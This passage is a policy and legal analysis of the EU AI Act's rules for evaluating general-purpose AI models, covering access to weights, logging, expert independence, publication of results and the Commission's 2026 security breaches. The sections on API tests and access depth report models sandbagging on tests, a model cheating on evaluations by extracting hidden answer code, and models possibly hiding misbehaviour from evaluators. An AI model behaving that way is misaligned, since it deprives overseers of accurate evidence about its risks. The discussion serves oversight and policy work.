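2. The person revealed misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity in order to protect the general public interest.
3. Workers disclosed the secret to their representatives, who needed it to do their job properly.
4. The person was protecting another legitimate interest that EU or national law recognises.

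The first two exceptions matter most here. Suppose an AI Office official learns that a developer hid tests in which its model helped to design a pathogen, and gives the results to a newspaper, which publishes them. The developer could sue for misuse of a trade secret, but the official could rely on the second exception and the newspaper on the first. Neither defence would succeed automatically, since a court would consider whether the official acted in the public interest and whether the newspaper needed to print so much detail.

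An EU official who discloses confidential information to the press could lose their job even if the exception in Article 78 applies. That exception covers only companies' secrets, so the official must still protect investigations and public security and observe the duty of professional secrecy in the EU treaties. The EU's Staff Regulations protect officials who report serious wrongdoing internally or to the EU's anti-fraud office. If that fails, officials can go to certain other EU bodies, such as the Parliament or the Ombudsman, but the rules do not list the press as an option.

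An employee of the developer has a safer option, because Article 78 does not normally bind them. They can send the results to the AI Office through its whistleblower tool, and the EU's Whistleblower Directive protects them from liability for disclosing a trade secret if they reasonably believe the report is necessary to reveal a breach. If they go to the press, the directive protects them only in narrower cases, for example where they first reported to the authorities and nobody took appropriate action in time, or where they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger.

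## The providers' case that the safeguards are too weak

The Commission published a draft of the procedural regulation on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. Two trade associations argued in their comments that the draft gave officials too much access to models and did too little to protect the information obtained. CCIA Europe (2026) represents computer, communications and internet companies. The members of BSA (2026), the Business Software Alliance, include OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere. No individual developer appears to have published a submission, so these two are probably the best public evidence of the companies' objections, though any one member might have put them differently.

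The Commission adopted the final text on 20 July. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, quoted much of the draft when it came out, and the submissions quote more, so readers can see most of what changed.

| Issue | Draft, 12 March | Final text, 20 July |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights | On the access list | Still on the list |
| Employee-level access | On the list | Still there, and expressly not the upper limit |
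| Link between access and purpose | No express test | Access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" |
| Provider's logs | "Disable and remove", to the extent necessary | "Disable", to the extent necessary |
| Provider's say over experts | None | Reasoned observations |
| Experts' declarations of interest | Not compulsory | Compulsory |
| Article 78(2) duties for experts | No express rule | Apply to experts |
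| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |
| Time to object to disclosure | One week | One week |

### Whether the access list goes beyond the Act

The draft's list of kinds of access was much longer than the one in Article 92(3) of the Act, which names only APIs, source code and "further appropriate technical means and tools". CCIA Europe called the access unlimited and "clearly disproportionate". If the list goes beyond the Act, a court could annul it, because the Commission may use an implementing regulation only to fill in the details of a law. In *Parliament v Commission* (2014), a case about a network of employment offices, the Court of Justice held that such a regulation may not supplement or amend the law.

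The point matters most for weights, which Article 92 does not mention. BSA asked the Commission to delete them from the list. A provider could point out that Annex VII expressly names trained models, and this contrast probably does keep weights out of reach under Article 74(13). But Article 74(13) grants access only to source code, whereas Article 92(3) grants access to the model and gives source code as one example of the means. A model consists largely of its weights, so it would be odd if access to the model excluded them.

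BSA itself describes Article 92(3) as "deliberately open-ended" and relies more on the rule that access must serve the purpose of the evaluation. A court would probably uphold the reference to weights and leave providers to argue that the weights were unnecessary for a particular request.

The associations' case on source code is much weaker. BSA wanted source code removed from the draft regulation's list because it saw no added value in reading the code and feared that proprietary information could reach competitors. But the Act itself names source code, so removing it from the draft would have changed nothing. When CCIA Europe contrasts the draft with Article 92(3), it ends its quotation just before the words "including source code".

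In the preamble, the European Commission cites legal certainty and proportionality as its reasons for regulating access in more detail. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, accepted the first reason and welcomed the list because it makes long legal battles over access less likely. That seems right about weights, because a provider now knows that the Commission may ask for them. But because the list is open-ended, a provider still doesn't know what the Commission may *not* ask for, which was the associations' complaint.

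The final text does a little more for proportionality. BSA had objected that no test linked the extent of access to the evaluation's purpose. The Actuarial Association of Europe, whose members use these models in insurance and pensions rather than build them, also pointed out the missing upper limit in its *Response to the European Commission Consultation on the Draft Implementing Regulation* (2026). The Commission then required access to be "appropriate". The actuaries had suggested the stricter "necessary and proportionate", although the EU treaties already require the Commission to act proportionately.

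The associations lost more clearly on employee-level access. CCIA Europe called it a "dangerous precedent" that went far beyond similar EU laws. AI & Partners, a Dutch business association whose comments PPC Land reported, objected that the standard depends on the provider, so a company that gives its engineers access to everything would have to show officials more than a company that doesn't. The Commission removed that inconsistency in the way the industry least wanted. The final wording doesn't limit officials to what employees can access, so a company can't shield its weights by locking its own staff out of them.

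A smaller objection came from BSA, which feared that a power to "modify system state" would let officials alter a live model that customers were using, and asked that they be allowed only to inspect. The draft's wording was garbled ("system state interaction with the model"). The final text refers to the system state "during interaction with the model", which suggests that it means the state in the evaluator's own session. This addresses most of BSA's concern, though a clause confining changes to a separate copy would have addressed all of it.

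BSA also asked what access to hosting infrastructure means when the provider rents its servers from a cloud company and has no right to let officials in. It wanted the duty to cover only infrastructure that the provider owns or controls, with a separate procedure for approaching the host. The Commission made no change on this point. It could hardly fine a provider for failing to give access to something the provider doesn't control, because fines require intent or negligence, but the provider would be relying on that argument after it had already failed to give access. The problem is less serious for models whose weights anyone can download. They may be running in thousands of places, but the Commission can download a copy and test it on its own machines.

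### API access first, anything deeper last

CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to start with documents, test the model through an API if those proved insufficient, and use deeper access only as a last resort, because deeper access exposes "extremely sensitive proprietary information". BSA wanted the regulation to require a structured dialogue before any access decision, since a provider's account of its own tests and safeguards might make deeper access unnecessary.

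The Commission adopted neither proposal, and the Act gives them limited support. CCIA Europe relies on Article 92(1), but acknowledges in its own summary of the article that only the compliance ground depends on insufficient information. It also cites Article 78(2), which limits requests for data to what is strictly necessary but does not rank the methods. The Act makes structured dialogue optional, so a regulation making it compulsory would arguably have added to the law, as the associations say the access list does.

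A fixed order would also work badly for some evaluations. Ordinary API testing can't show whether a thief could retrain a model to drop its safeguards, so requiring officials to try it first would waste several weeks. Where API access is enough, the word "appropriate" should already rule out a demand for the weights.

CCIA Europe still has a reasonable point about explanations. Under the Act, the Commission must state the purpose of and reasons for a request, but no provision expressly requires it to explain why a less intrusive method would be inadequate. The Commission could have added that requirement with little effort. A provider that challenges a demand for its weights will have to persuade a court that the general duty to give reasons includes this explanation.

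### Guarding the weights and opening them

BSA's strongest argument about weights is that forcing developers to open them to outsiders "directly contradicts" regulators' growing expectation that developers will control who can reach the weights of their best models at every stage of a model's life. It cites a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND that catalogued 38 ways of attacking model weights, and it notes that anyone who has the weights can adapt the model to new purposes, which no regulator needs to do. BSA believes the AI Office could do its work through controlled API access with an audit trail, joint testing, or a secure environment that leaves the weights in the developer's custody.

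The word "contradicts" is too strong, because banks must keep their customers' records secret and also show them to supervisors, and these duties are generally seen as compatible. BSA also overstates when it treats retraining as something only a thief would do, since evaluators may need to retrain a model briefly to find out what it can do. But there is a practical problem when evaluators take a copy away, because the developer then depends on the security of computers it doesn't run.

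The secure environment would remove most of this conflict, because there would be no second copy to steal. The final regulation permits this arrangement but does not give it preference, and the preamble does not explain why. The Commission could have made it the normal method, with an exception for cases where working on the provider's machines would compromise the tests. BSA went much further and asked, without success, for weights to be removed from the list altogether.

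BSA also compares the regulation with the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic committed to. The code lets signatories offer API access, testing on their premises or secure hardware instead of giving outside evaluators the weights. This comparison doesn't show much, because signatories choose which evaluators to admit, whereas the Act gives officials powers that a voluntary code couldn't, so that they can investigate companies that may have hidden something.

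BSA also warns that if Brussels can compel access to weights, jurisdictions with "weaker security, rule-of-law, or adversarial interests" will do the same. A hostile government could make such demands without a European example, but a developer that sells worldwide could find it harder to refuse them once it had given its weights to the Commission. The EU has also weakened its own position a little, because it has negotiated trade agreements that restrict demands for source code. The precedent would be much less useful to a hostile government if the EU examined weights only on the developer's premises, which is one more reason to regret that the regulation leaves the place of access to each decision.

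### Switching off the logs

The draft let the Commission order a provider to "disable and remove" any logging that could record the Commission's access. Both associations wanted this power deleted. Providers use logs to check that people given access to their code, weights and servers use it only for the evaluation. BSA argues that providers could not check this without logs, and that Article 92 contains no basis for the power. CCIA Europe adds that switching logs off could cause a provider to breach other duties, including the Act's cybersecurity requirement for models with systemic risk and the rules that data-protection and financial regulators enforce.

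The actuaries, who had no secrets of their own to protect, also objected. They pointed out that inspectors commonly keep an audit trail as a safeguard. Their second point, which should worry the Commission more than the providers, was that without an audit trail the Commission might struggle to prove what tests it ran if it later took action against the provider.

Uuk disagreed, calling the power "welcome and proportionate" because a provider that watched the tests might adapt its model to them. The regulation likewise justifies the power on the grounds of the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality.

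In the final text the Commission only removed the words "and remove". This helps providers somewhat, because they can turn logging back on when the evaluation ends without having to dismantle their monitoring software or, on a harsher reading of the draft, delete existing records. The draft already limited the Commission's power with the words "to the extent necessary", as PPC Land's quotation and Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* both show, so that limit was not a concession. Neither association mentions it.

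The necessity condition deserves more attention than they gave it. An order to stop recording both who connected and what they asked would usually go further than necessary. The condition also weakens CCIA Europe's argument about conflicting duties, because an order that forced a provider to break data-protection law would be hard to justify as necessary when a narrower one was available.

The objection on legal basis is more plausible here than for weights. The Act authorises the Commission to set the arrangements and conditions for evaluations, and a rule that keeps the tests secret can count as a condition. But telling a company what it may record on its own computers goes further, and a court might want clearer wording in the Act.

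The associations' main complaint still stands. The Commission decides what is necessary, and the regulation does not require it to keep a record of its access or show one to the provider. BSA suggested that both sides agree on a logging protocol in advance, which would have addressed both the providers' and the actuaries' concerns. CCIA Europe suggested controlled evaluation environments in which logging continues. The Commission can still agree to either in a particular case, but a provider has no right to insist.

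### One expert, several competitors

CCIA Europe observed that nothing in the draft stopped one expert from evaluating the models of several competing providers. The expert might inadvertently reveal one company's methods while working with another. The association also feared that providers would receive uniform advice, presumably because an attacker who found a weakness in one company's defences could expect to find it in the others.

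The final regulation adds "any previous appointment to conduct evaluations on behalf of the Commission" to the factors the Commission must consider when it judges an expert's independence. This doesn't fit the risk CCIA Europe described very well, because that risk comes from what an expert knows after testing a rival's model for the Commission, and the testing doesn't make the expert dependent on the rival. The factor may have more to do with experts who come to rely on the Commission for work, and it doesn't forbid repeat appointments.

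A ban would be difficult in practice because few people can do this work. Uuk described the pool of qualified candidates as "very limited" and proposed letting people move directly from a developer to an evaluator's job until August 2028. Competitors would find that alarming, but Uuk also proposed barring experts from taking a job with any provider of general-purpose models for 12 months after an appointment. The Commission did not adopt this rule. Although the Future of Life Institute is not an ally of the industry, its proposal would have protected what experts remember better than anything CCIA Europe requested.

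CCIA Europe had more success with its other demands about experts:

- It wanted a formal way to object to an expert, since a provider may know of ties to competitors or past lawsuits that the Commission doesn't. Providers can now submit observations, although these come after the appointment and don't suspend it.
- It wanted strict duties to delete data. The final text imposes them by applying Article 78(2) to experts.
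- It wanted the Commission to verify an expert's security arrangements before the appointment and to treat them as compulsory. The Commission must now "assess" them as well as take them into account, but the regulation still sets no minimum standard.

The association also opposed the direct appointment of scientific panel members, arguing that the Act does not give the panel the job of evaluating models. That is wrong, since Article 92(2) expressly allows the Commission to choose experts from the panel. Its worry about impartiality is better founded, because a panel member could vote to send the AI Office an alert about a model and then be appointed to test whether the alert was justified. The declarations of interest that the Commission added to the final text may not reveal such a conflict, because a vote on the panel is not a financial interest.

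### Access to the file and the time to object

CCIA Europe argued that the rules on access to the file let third parties see sensitive information, even source code, sometimes without redactions. It wanted access to be on a need-to-know basis and the Commission to have less discretion over what to redact. The Commission kept the draft's structure, which gives unredacted documents only to the accused provider's named outside advisers.

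The risk to source code looks smaller than CCIA Europe suggests. The Commission can demand information only from the provider under investigation, so the case file would normally contain a rival's code only if the rival had volunteered it.

There is also some tension in CCIA Europe's position. It makes the complaint under the heading "procedural fairness and rights of defence", but access to the file is itself a right of defence, and a member facing a fine would want as much access as possible. Its members could easily be on either side of a case, which may be why it asks for both confidentiality and access.

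CCIA Europe had a better argument on deadlines and got part of what it asked for. The draft gave a provider as little as 14 days to answer preliminary findings. The association asked for at least four weeks, as in EU competition law, and up to two months in complex cases. The final minimum is 21 days, and a provider can ask for more time. The association also wanted the Commission to be able to waive the 50-page limit on replies. It did not get this, but that matters less because 50 pages, at the maximum of 4,700 characters each, hold about 39,000 words.

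The Commission also kept its power to order interim measures before a case opens. CCIA Europe wanted to delete this power, or at least give providers a hearing first. The draft let the Commission reopen closed cases "at any time", and the final text drops those words but sets no time limit. The actuaries had asked for one because systemic risks might change for reasons unrelated to the provider's conduct, so their objection also still holds.

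The one-week period for a company to object before the Commission discloses material the company considers confidential did not change either. CCIA Europe had asked only that an extension be possible when there were many documents. If the Commission rejected a company's claims on 200 documents at once, the company would have to respond on about 40 every working day. It would already have explained each claim, but would now have to answer the Commission's reasons for rejecting them. The regulation's general rule on extensions covers time limits "set by the Commission" and requests from "the provider concerned". That rule probably doesn't help, because the regulation itself sets the one-week limit and the company objecting may be a customer or competitor of the provider.

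BSA wanted oral hearings and an independent arbiter for procedural disputes, as in competition cases, but the Commission provided neither. A company that needs more than a week therefore has to ask the officials who want to disclose its documents, or go to court.

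## The case for deeper access and less secrecy

Many safety researchers and some lawyers worry that officials will see too little, while the trade associations worry that they will see too much. The provider builds the model, chooses most of the tests and writes the documents that the AI Office reads first. Officials can only follow up on what they know to ask about, and Article 78 keeps the provider's answers from outsiders who might notice what is missing. On this view, the confidentiality rules protect companies far more than they protect the people exposed to a dangerous model, who have to trust that the regulator looked properly.

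Providers can have a lot of control over voluntary testing. In June 2026 METR (2026), a donation-funded organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the report. METR didn't change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight. In an earlier pilot, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had no right to approve the report, but each could withdraw without public notice, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and dropped out.

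The AI Office is in a stronger position, because a provider cannot withdraw from a compulsory evaluation. Uuk, writing for the Future of Life Institute in April 2026, wanted it to go further than the draft procedural regulation allowed, and made seven recommendations. The Commission acted on few of them:

| Recommendation | Final regulation |
| --- | --- |
| Stricter independence rules for experts | Partly adopted |
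| Interim measures for models already on sale, and after a case opens | No change |
| Confidentiality for complainants' identities | No express rule |
| Grounds and maximum amounts for daily penalties | Not included |
| Published summaries of findings, and a way for outsiders to submit evidence | Not included |
| Evaluations long enough for the model's complexity and risk | Not included |
| Access to versions with and without safeguards | Not mentioned, but probably possible |

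### What API tests can miss

A model that recognises a test may perform badly on purpose, as the experts suspected in the cyber-risk example. Evaluators who see only the wrong answers may miss this behaviour, which researchers call sandbagging. Uuk's example is OpenAI's o3. In April 2025 METR warned that its evaluation of o3 was "not robust to sandbagging by the model" and that it had limited access to information it needed to interpret the results. Uuk concludes that nobody could have detected deliberate underperformance without seeing the model's internal reasoning, and uses the example to argue for access to weights and hosting infrastructure.

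The example doesn't support that much. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and a provider can share that text through an API. OpenAI did so for GPT-5.6 Sol and also supplied a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. The four companies in METR's pilot shared raw reasoning too. Providers have therefore fixed much of what METR complained about in 2025 without handing over any weights.

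METR's report on Sol contains a better argument for deeper access. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, for example by extracting hidden code that described the expected answer. METR measures a model's ability by how long a human would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol's result was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considers neither figure robust. Access to the weights wouldn't reduce this uncertainty much, because it comes mainly from the tasks and how to score them.

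But METR also found it reassuring that Sol misbehaved fairly openly, since a developer that catches this would probably catch something worse. A later model that seemed well behaved might have learned to hide its misbehaviour. METR thinks evaluators cannot rule that out with traditional pre-release tests and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. The AI Office would want to know what the developer's monitoring had caught and whether training had taught the model to disguise its reasoning. Much of that evidence is in company records, so a request for information might be more useful than a copy of the weights.

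### How deep the access should go

Uuk also cites a January 2026 study of what outside evaluators receive. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that evaluators usually work with limited access, limited information and little time. They propose three levels of access, each including everything in the one before:

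| Level | What evaluators can do | What they learn | Suggested use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Query the model, read its reasoning, use versions without safety training, switch off filters | Topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions, how its safeguards work | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| 2 | Retrain the model on their own data, see the probabilities behind its outputs | How the developer ran its own tests | Large gains in ability |
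| 3 | Read and change internal calculations, examine the safety filters directly | Detailed make-up of the training data, full internal test reports | Very large gains, or when a release decision depends on the results |

The levels are meant to help interpret the EU code of practice, which requires providers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer level 2 now. Level 3 is more experimental. When they wrote, no outside evaluator had tried it on a model whose developer kept the weights private, and the evidence that it works better comes from models whose weights anyone can download. The argument for level 3 is strongest for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, because evaluators may find it very hard to detect one by querying the model, even if they have the whole training data set.

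On paper, the AI Office can already go beyond level 3, because it can ask for the weights. The levels might still help it show that a particular request is "appropriate".

The strongest objection to deeper access is that a leak does more harm as access gets deeper. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators at level 2 could use output probabilities to work out a model's size and architecture, and that level 3 might let them reconstruct some of its weights. They answer that the weights can stay on the developer's servers and that evaluators can work through temporary accounts with limited permissions. Some evaluators also limit what their own staff know. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. These precautions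 are sensible, but Charnock and colleagues rely mostly on practice in other industries to argue that they will be enough.

They also recommend audit trails, which are hard to reconcile with the Commission's power to have a provider's logs switched off, a power Uuk supports. A pilot described in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) suggests that providers can protect their models without reading the tests. Three Google DeepMind researchers write that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". MINT Research also reports that Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, launched the auditing organisation AVERI in January 2026. Its founding framework, which has 47 co-authors, argues that credible audits need deep and secure access to non-public information, so the demand for access also comes from people who have worked at a developer.

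### Versions without safeguards, and more time

Uuk wanted the regulation to give the Commission access to a model both before and after the developer adds safeguards. Testing the model without safeguards shows the most it can do, and testing it with them shows how much risk remains for the public. Testing only the version with safeguards could miss a danger that returns when someone gets around them.

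The final text doesn't mention model versions without safeguards, but "internal access" probably covers any that the provider already has. A provider could hardly call a request for them unusual. Charnock and colleagues put these versions in their lowest access level, partly because the code of practice requires signatories to share the version with the fewest safeguards as part of monitoring after release. It is less clear whether the Commission could make a provider create a version that doesn't exist. Evaluators with access to the weights could remove the safety training themselves, so the Commission has a reason to ask for that access. A version without safeguards is also the one a thief would most want, so it should stay on the provider's servers wherever possible.

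Outside evaluators had one week to test Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues, although the code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators can run existing tests in a week, but they usually can't design new ones or repeat those that failed. Uuk asked for evaluation periods that match a model's complexity and risk, with a right to extend them.

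The Commission left out a minimum length for evaluations, but this may not matter much because the regulation sets no maximum either. Companies rush outside testers mainly to meet a launch date, and the AI Office will usually be testing a model already on sale. A stated minimum could even work against the Office if providers began to treat it as a limit. Long evaluations do have drawbacks, since the provider's staff must support them and the model may be out of date by the end.

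### Publishing the results

Uuk's most far-reaching proposal is for the Commission to publish a summary of its findings after each evaluation, with genuine trade secrets removed. Otherwise journalists, civil-society groups and the European Parliament will struggle to judge whether the AI Office is using its powers well, because they could hardly tell whether it had tested ten models and found nothing or tested none.

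Margoni and King (2026) describe the Act's transparency rules for general-purpose models as layered, so that small audiences get sensitive information in confidence and everyone gets the information needed for public accountability. Under the Act, regulators get detailed documentation on training data and the public gets a summary. Uuk is in effect asking for the same treatment of evaluations.

The main objection is that results can teach people how to attack a model. A report explaining how evaluators got past a filter on questions about pathogens would help others do the same. Charnock and colleagues make a similar point about internal test transcripts. Publishing the test questions would also spoil them for later use. A provider could also fairly complain if the Commission announced bad results before giving it a chance to reply.

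Most of these problems concern the detail and timing of a report. After hearing the provider's views and waiting for urgent repairs, the Commission could publish which risks it tested, what kind of access it had, whether the safeguards held and whether the provider fixed any faults. It could leave out the prompts and methods.

Readers would still have to trust whoever decided what to remove. In March 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6. METR had read an unredacted version, and its review commented on the redactions. The AI Office could ask a member of the scientific panel to do the same for its summaries, but the reviewer would need to be fairly independent. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR admits that its need for good relations with companies affected which redactions it challenged, and that it sometimes left out unflattering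 claims that were neither well supported nor very relevant.

The final regulation neither requires nor forbids published summaries, so the AI Office could start issuing them without a change in the law, as long as it respected Article 78. The regulation also left out Uuk's proposal to let researchers and civil-society groups formally submit evidence during a case, as interested third parties can in EU competition law. Researchers and civil-society groups can still write to the AI Office, but they have no right to take part in a case.

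### Companies that report their own supplier

According to Uuk, a company that complains about its model provider could lose the service, get worse access or face higher prices. Uuk recommends that the Commission keep a complainant's identity confidential unless it adopts a reasoned decision to disclose it.

Providers can reply that they need to know who is accusing them. A provider accused of withholding documentation from a customer can't show that it sent the documents unless it knows which customer complained. Uuk accepts that a complainant may not stay anonymous until the end of a case, which is why the proposal allows disclosure for good reason. The accused provider has no right to see the file before the preliminary findings, so a period of secrecy would do it little harm.

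Under the final text, a complainant can still ask the Commission to keep its name confidential, but only under the ordinary rules, which set a one-week limit for objections. A small company deciding whether to complain would probably want a firmer promise. Of the recommendations the Commission rejected, this one seems the easiest to defend, since it would have added only a sentence or two to the text and would not have exposed anyone's secrets.

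### Who counts as independent

Uuk compares the Commission's rules on experts with those of two older EU agencies. The European Medicines Agency restricts experts who have worked for the drug industry in the previous three years, and the European Food Safety Authority asks experts to declare their interests over five years. For AI experts, the Commission must consider contracts from at least the previous 12 months.

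Until August 2028, the proposal would let experts come straight from a developer, which is looser than the Commission's own rule. After that, a conflict of interest with any provider in the previous 12 months would exclude an expert. Ties to the provider under evaluation in the two years before those 12 months would also count, but would not automatically exclude anyone. In both periods, experts could have no current ties to any provider, including research funding, advisory roles and arrangements for access to computing.

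Uuk's rule could exclude the people best able to do the work. METR gives technical assistance to the AI Office, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to models and free usage. METR takes no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it would probably have to give up the free access before the Commission could appoint it under the rule. Uuk proposes that the EU train and fund a profession of independent evaluators, which is a good idea but will take years.

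Disclosure of interests is a reasonable compromise while the field is small, and the Commission moved towards Uuk's position by adding declarations of interest. These follow the scientific panel's rule, which Uuk cites as also covering close relatives. Uuk also wanted the declarations published, which the procedural regulation does not mention. Uuk wanted dismissal to be compulsory for experts whose independence is compromised, but the final text leaves it optional.

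Uuk and the Actuarial Association of Europe asked for clearer standards of competence. The actuaries suggested choosing some experts who know statistics and methods of explaining AI decisions, so that officials could assess a model without full disclosure. That would work for many questions about reliability, but explanations based only on a model's outputs can mislead if the model is hiding what it can do. The Commission left the selection criteria to its calls for experts.

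### Whether companies claim too much secrecy

Some lawyers think companies can use trade secrecy to avoid scrutiny altogether. In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, an Oxford Law Blogs article, Gauci argues that a company can obstruct or delay an authority just by asserting that something is confidential, while the authority may have to go to court to see it. Gauci calls this "defensive opacity", meaning that companies win by delay rather than because their claims are good.

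Gauci relies on *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a credit-scoring case that the Court of Justice decided in February 2025. A company had cited trade secrets in refusing to explain an automated decision to the person it affected. The Court held that a data-protection authority or a court, not the company, had to weigh the secret against the person's right to an explanation. The ruling concerns data-protection law and doesn't directly decide cases under the AI Act, but it makes an outright refusal harder to defend.

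The argument is mostly wrong about what regulators can see. Article 78 governs how officials treat information they obtain, and gives companies no right to withhold it. A model provider that blacks out part of an answer risks a fine for supplying incomplete information. In fining cases, the Commission can require reasons for each secrecy claim and treat unsupported claims as invalid, a power that CCIA Europe considers too broad. Gauci proposes giving companies 30 days to justify their claims, but the Commission can already set a shorter deadline in fining cases. *High-risk AI transparency?*, an academic paper on the Act, likewise concludes that oversight bodies have broad rights to information.

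Gauci's argument is stronger where no such duty applies. Article 78 does not require companies to justify secrecy claims to the national authorities that check high-risk systems, so practice will depend on national law. A 30-day deadline would help those authorities decide quickly what they can share or publish, but it would need to allow extensions for very large files.

The argument is strongest for information meant for the public. A provider writes its own summary of training content and decides what to leave out, and no official checks the omissions before publication. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, Compliance, and Confidentiality* suggests that some platforms may exploit claims of inscrutability to delay or avoid their reporting duties, and reports the view that secrecy claims should have to pass a public-interest test. A copyright holder who suspects that a summary is too vague can't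 see what is missing, so someone with access to the full record would have to apply the test. For general-purpose models, the AI Office is the only public body that could routinely do this.

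## Can the enforcers keep source code and weights secure?

Deeper access would give officials more of the developers' secrets, so both sides' arguments depend partly on how well officials protect them. Article 78 requires "adequate and effective" security, but that requirement alone doesn't prevent theft. The Commission's recent security record is mixed, and it has published very little about how it would guard a model.

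### The Commission's breaches in 2026

Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, counts three cyber incidents that the Commission disclosed in 2026.

On 30 January, the Commission detected an attack on the system that manages its staff's mobile devices. It contained the attack within nine hours and found no sign that the attackers had got into the devices themselves, according to Insurance Journal's *EU Discloses January Cyberattack That Exposed Some Staff Data* (2026). The attackers may have obtained staff names and phone numbers. At the time, flaws in Ivanti's device-management software were being widely exploited. BeyondMachines notes that the same wave of attacks hit the Dutch data protection authority, which is likely to be a national enforcer of the AI Act.

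The March breach was worse. CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, traced it to Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws. Criminals had tampered with Trivy, and the Commission received the altered version through normal updates. On 19 March an attacker used it to steal a key to the Commission's Amazon cloud accounts. Five days later, suspicious activity and unusually heavy network traffic set off alerts. The attacker took about 92 GB of compressed data belonging to up to 71 clients of the Commission's web-hosting service, and an extortion group published it on 28 March.

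The account ran public websites, and CERT-EU found no sign that the attacker had moved into other accounts, although the key would have allowed it. A careful office would never put weights on such an account, but the computers used for evaluations could be compromised in the same way. They also need software, and the attacker got in through a security tool that the Commission had updated in the ordinary way.

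The size of model weights offers some protection. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 GB, or eleven times what the March attacker took. Copying that much should be easier to notice, provided someone is watching the traffic. Source code is far smaller, and an attacker could copy it unnoticed in minutes.

The Commission detected the third attack on 22 October. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, called it an "AI generated cyber campaign" that misused a publicly available tool, as Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026) reported. Politico identified the tool as ARTEX, which uses commercial AI models to find and exploit weaknesses. Martin relays reports that the attack disrupted payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation for more than ten days. The attackers also took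 names and email addresses from EU Academy, a training website. On 23 November Regnier would not say whether the Commission had the campaign under control, according to ABC News' *European Commission warns EU Academy users of data leak after AI-driven cyberattack* (2026).

Neither the Commission nor CERT-EU has reported that any of these attacks exposed a company's AI Act files. The first two attacks are weak evidence that such files are secure, because the AI Office sent its first formal requests only in late August. The October attack is the first real test, and the investigation is still open.

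The attack also shows how late a provider might hear of a problem. The Commission confirmed it publicly four weeks after detecting it, and only because Politico had reported it. Regnier argued that defensive measures work better out of public view, which is reasonable while an attacker still has access. The Commission did notify the people affected, and EU institutions must report significant incidents to CERT-EU within 24 hours. But a provider whose code was in the affected systems would depend on the Commission deciding to tell it.

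### Company secrets that EU bodies have held before

The most worrying precedent is the breach of the European Medicines Agency. In December 2020 the agency disclosed that attackers had broken into its systems and accessed documents that Pfizer and BioNTech had submitted for approval of their Covid vaccine. The attackers had been looking for Covid files, and they altered some of the documents before a selection appeared online the following month. An AI regulator that held the weights of a leading model would be just as obvious a target, and a stolen model is useful to the thief in a way that an approval file is not.

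The Commission's own large cases have mostly involved data and documents, which are less dangerous than weights. For its 2017 decision on Google's shopping service, it analysed 5.2 terabytes of search results, several times the size of a trillion-parameter model. In January 2025, it used the Digital Services Act to ask X for internal documents on its recommendation algorithm and access to some of its commercial APIs.

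The Commission's 2004 decision in the Microsoft competition case provided for an outside trustee with access to the source code of the relevant products. The EU's General Court struck down that part of the decision in 2007 because the Commission could not pass its investigative powers to someone acting independently of it. The AI Act avoids this problem by expressly allowing experts to evaluate models on the Commission's behalf.

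None of these three cases is known to have led to a leak. This is only weak evidence in the Commission's favour, because a competent spy would leave no trace of copying.

### What it takes to protect weights

The RAND report that BSA cites, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, is still the usual starting point. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, explains that the researchers estimated which attackers, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states, could carry out each of 38 kinds of attack. They then defined five security levels. The first stops amateurs, the third is meant to stop organised criminals and dishonest insiders, and the fifth is for a developer that a leading state has made a top target.

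A follow-up by RAND extends the framework to algorithmic insights, the ideas behind how a company builds its models, and lists 44 ways to attack them. RAND considers these insights harder to protect than weights because they are spread across many people and places. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first revision of a standard for the framework's fifth level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

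Developers are far below that level. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most leading developers were finishing level two and moving into level three, but acknowledged that no public source confirms this. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a more recent commentary, puts them at roughly level three. It would therefore be unfair to expect the Commission to withstand a determined foreign intelligence service, since the developers probably couldn't either. The more important question is whether a copy in Brussels would be easier to steal than the original. Even if both places are equally secure, a second copy adds risk because a thief needs to succeed at only one of them.

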